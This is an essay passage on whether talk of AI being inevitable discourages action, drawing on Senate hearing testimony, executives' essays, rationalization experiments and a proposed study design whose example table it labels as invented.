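If talk of inevitability discourages action, its effect on lawmakers matters more than its effect on most people, because lawmakers can restrict a technology. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024.

Rachel Leach grouped passages of one to six lines from 15 hours of testimony into themes. She found that industry witnesses often raised three themes that senators adopted: AI will bring tremendous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies are building it in the national interest. She puts the number of witnesses at 21 but counts industry representatives as ten of sixteen, so their share was between 48% and 63%.

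William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to think that laws to slow AI, or to shape it meaningfully, were out of reach.

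His words support only part of that conclusion. Blumenthal dismissed a pause, but he also complained that the gold rush had no rules and few people to enforce them, which is a reason to write rules. Less than two months later, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies developing advanced AI should need a licence from an independent oversight body. The belief therefore led Blumenthal to rule out stopping the technology, but not regulating it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also asked for a licensing agency at the first hearing, although Leach argues that Altman treated the arrival of powerful AI as given.

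Her study also shows that claims can lose their caveats as people repeat them. Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion and called this sum "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". His description resembles Fisher and Severini's account of why companies race.

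Leach points out that the industry's witnesses contradicted themselves by presenting AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that strict rules could hold it back. They could reply that American rules would slow American companies while AI advanced elsewhere. That reply is consistent, but they would be conceding that a government can affect who builds AI and when.

### What manifestos and executives' essays contain

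Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superhuman AI will probably wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology and free markets to make everyone richer. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on harm to marginalised communities and wants people to be free to refuse a technology altogether.

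Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in all three texts because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its author's remedy, but this stretches the word too far. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient unless he takes antibiotics is not a fatalist, because she is asking him to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute likewise predicts disaster to persuade governments to build an "off switch". Readers who respond to such a text may well take more action.

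Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked at 14 essays, book chapters and opinion pieces from 2017 to 2025, two each by seven AI executives and investors, including Altman and Andreessen. He labelled individual sentences and found that ten of the texts combined the promise of a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. His label covers both "main" and "inevitable", so we cannot tell from this figure how many of the ten called progress inevitable.

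Thirteen of the 14 texts acknowledged risks, then justified them, played them down or proposed a technological fix. Five of the seven authors were more enthusiastic about technology in their later text. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft became less enthusiastic and called for legal and political controls as well as technical ones.

These studies record what witnesses, senators, campaigners and executives said or wrote, so they cannot show how those words affected anyone. Blumenthal may have rejected a pause because of the testimony, or because of how he expected the Senate to vote. Pérez-Urbina deliberately makes no claims about effects on readers, and Oldenburg and Papyshev write that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

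### Accepting what seems certain

Psychologists have tested how people respond when an outcome starts to look likely. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people in California for *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). Each person read one of five expert forecasts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush, then rated how desirable each man's victory would be.

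Republicans rated Bush lower when he seemed likely to lose and Gore higher when he seemed likely to win. Democrats also rated Gore lower when he seemed likely to lose. They rated Bush slightly higher as his chances rose, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). People who supported neither party showed no significant change.

In a second experiment, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a large or small rise or cut in tuition fees. Students minded a large rise less when it seemed more likely, and valued a large cut less when it seemed less likely. The likelihood of small changes made no difference. The researchers conclude that people adjust their preferences to expected outcomes only when they care about the result.

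The adjustment was limited, since students still much preferred a cut to a rise. A student who minds a fee rise less will probably protest less, but the researchers measured only opinions, not actions.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that people can respond to a restriction in opposite ways depending on whether it is certain or only likely. They told 76 undergraduates that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government would definitely introduce the limits, and others that it would do so if a majority of officials voted in favour, which was likely. Compared with students who had read only about the experts, those who thought the limits were certain liked them more, and those who thought they were only likely tended to like them less. Both effects were strong among frequent drivers and absent among people who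 rarely drove.

The second experiment looked at how 258 Americans responded to a ban on using phones while driving. Those who read that the ban was certain to apply to them attached less importance to using a phone at the wheel than those who read about the same ban in India. Those who read that officials might still reject the ban attached more importance to using a phone at the wheel, even when the chance of rejection was quite small.

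For technology forecasts, this suggests that "AI will replace your job" and "AI will very probably replace your job" could provoke opposite reactions. But the evidence is thin, because the speed-limit experiment had about 25 people in each group and the phone experiment about 32, and several of the results only just reached statistical significance. The results are also hard to reconcile with the Stanford study, in which students minded a large fee rise less when it was 80% likely than when it was 20% likely. If any remaining doubt provoked resistance, the students should have resisted in both cases. Drivers may have reacted differently from students because they were losing a freedom rather than money.

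Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies, one of them preregistered. She questioned San Franciscans about a ban on plastic water bottles, people in Ontario about a smoking ban, and Americans about Donald Trump's presidency. In all three, people rationalised the change more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, even people who viewed Trump's presidency negatively became slightly more positive in the week after his inauguration, and the shift did not depend on learning anything new about him.

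The start date of Ontario's smoking ban was public, yet acceptance still jumped when the ban took effect. If people respond to AI in the same way, its arrival will increase their acceptance more than a forecast for 2045 will, and opponents will have the best chance of finding support before it arrives. But AI has been arriving gradually, not on a particular day as the ban did, so there may be no single moment when acceptance jumps, and people may get used to each step before the next.

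### When a near date prompts action

Polls on AI often record what people expect without showing whether the expectation changes what they do. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* reports surveys from August 2026 in which 91% of the company's responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff are building the technology, so they are not passive. But people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to take a job at an AI company, so the gap does not show that the expectation made them work harder.

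In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that randomly assigned what people read. Headlines about AI as a threat to human existence made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. A frightening forecast therefore need not distract people from other problems. The experiments did not test whether calling the outcome inevitable makes a difference, or whether participants later acted on their concerns.

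Events in 2026 suggest that a near date can mobilise people. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that month that AGI was already here. In November he and Altman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

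These people think powerful AI will arrive very soon or already has, and they are asking for more control over it. But other events that autumn, such as OpenAI pausing its most advanced training and AI systems solving famous mathematical problems, could have raised concern without a forecast. Attention can also fade before it leads to a law.

Still, near dates might motivate politicians in particular. An American senator elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033. A danger predicted for 2029 falls within that term, while one predicted for 2045 is easy to leave to a successor.

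A near date can also discourage the remedies that take longest. Thirteen years passed between the warning about the ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol. Someone who expects superhuman AI within three years may see no point in starting work on a similar treaty or training for a career in AI policy. If the date turns out to be ten years too early, the treaty and the trained people will be missing when they are needed. If Fisher and Severini are right, a date that makes citizens demand limits may also make companies race harder.

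### How to separate the two effects

The forecast "AI will surpass us by 2029, whatever anyone does" combines a near date, which may prompt action, with a claim of inevitability, which may discourage it. An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning each person one of four forecasts, combining a date of 2029 or 2045 with either "whatever anyone does" or "if companies keep investing and governments allow it". All four would give the same probability, since the earlier experiments suggest that likelihood alone changes how people feel.

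Participants would then decide whether to give part of their payment to a group campaigning for AI regulation. Six months later, the researchers would ask participants whether they had written to a politician, started a course or changed how much they were saving. Other people would read the same forecasts and report how inevitable the outcome seemed. Kay and colleagues used this method to check that their wording worked without making the main participants suspicious.

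The results might look like this invented example, which gives the share of people who donate:

| Wording | 2029 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| If companies and governments let it happen | 26% | 20% |
| Whatever anyone does | 22% | 16% |

Here the nearer date raises donations by six percentage points and the claim of inevitability lowers them by four. Someone who compared only the conditional forecast for 2045 with the forecast of an inevitable outcome in 2029 would see donations rise from 20% to 22%, and might conclude that talk of inevitability is harmless.

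Such a study would need about 1,450 people for each wording, or 2,900 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 16%. To test whether talk of inevitability discourages people more at one date than at the other, it would need about four times as many people, if that difference were also four percentage points.

Reading one paragraph online is also a poor substitute for hearing the same message for years, and the general public does not write laws. Researchers could test conditions closer to those of the Senate hearings by sending different versions of a briefing on AI to randomly chosen state legislators, then comparing which bills they sponsored.
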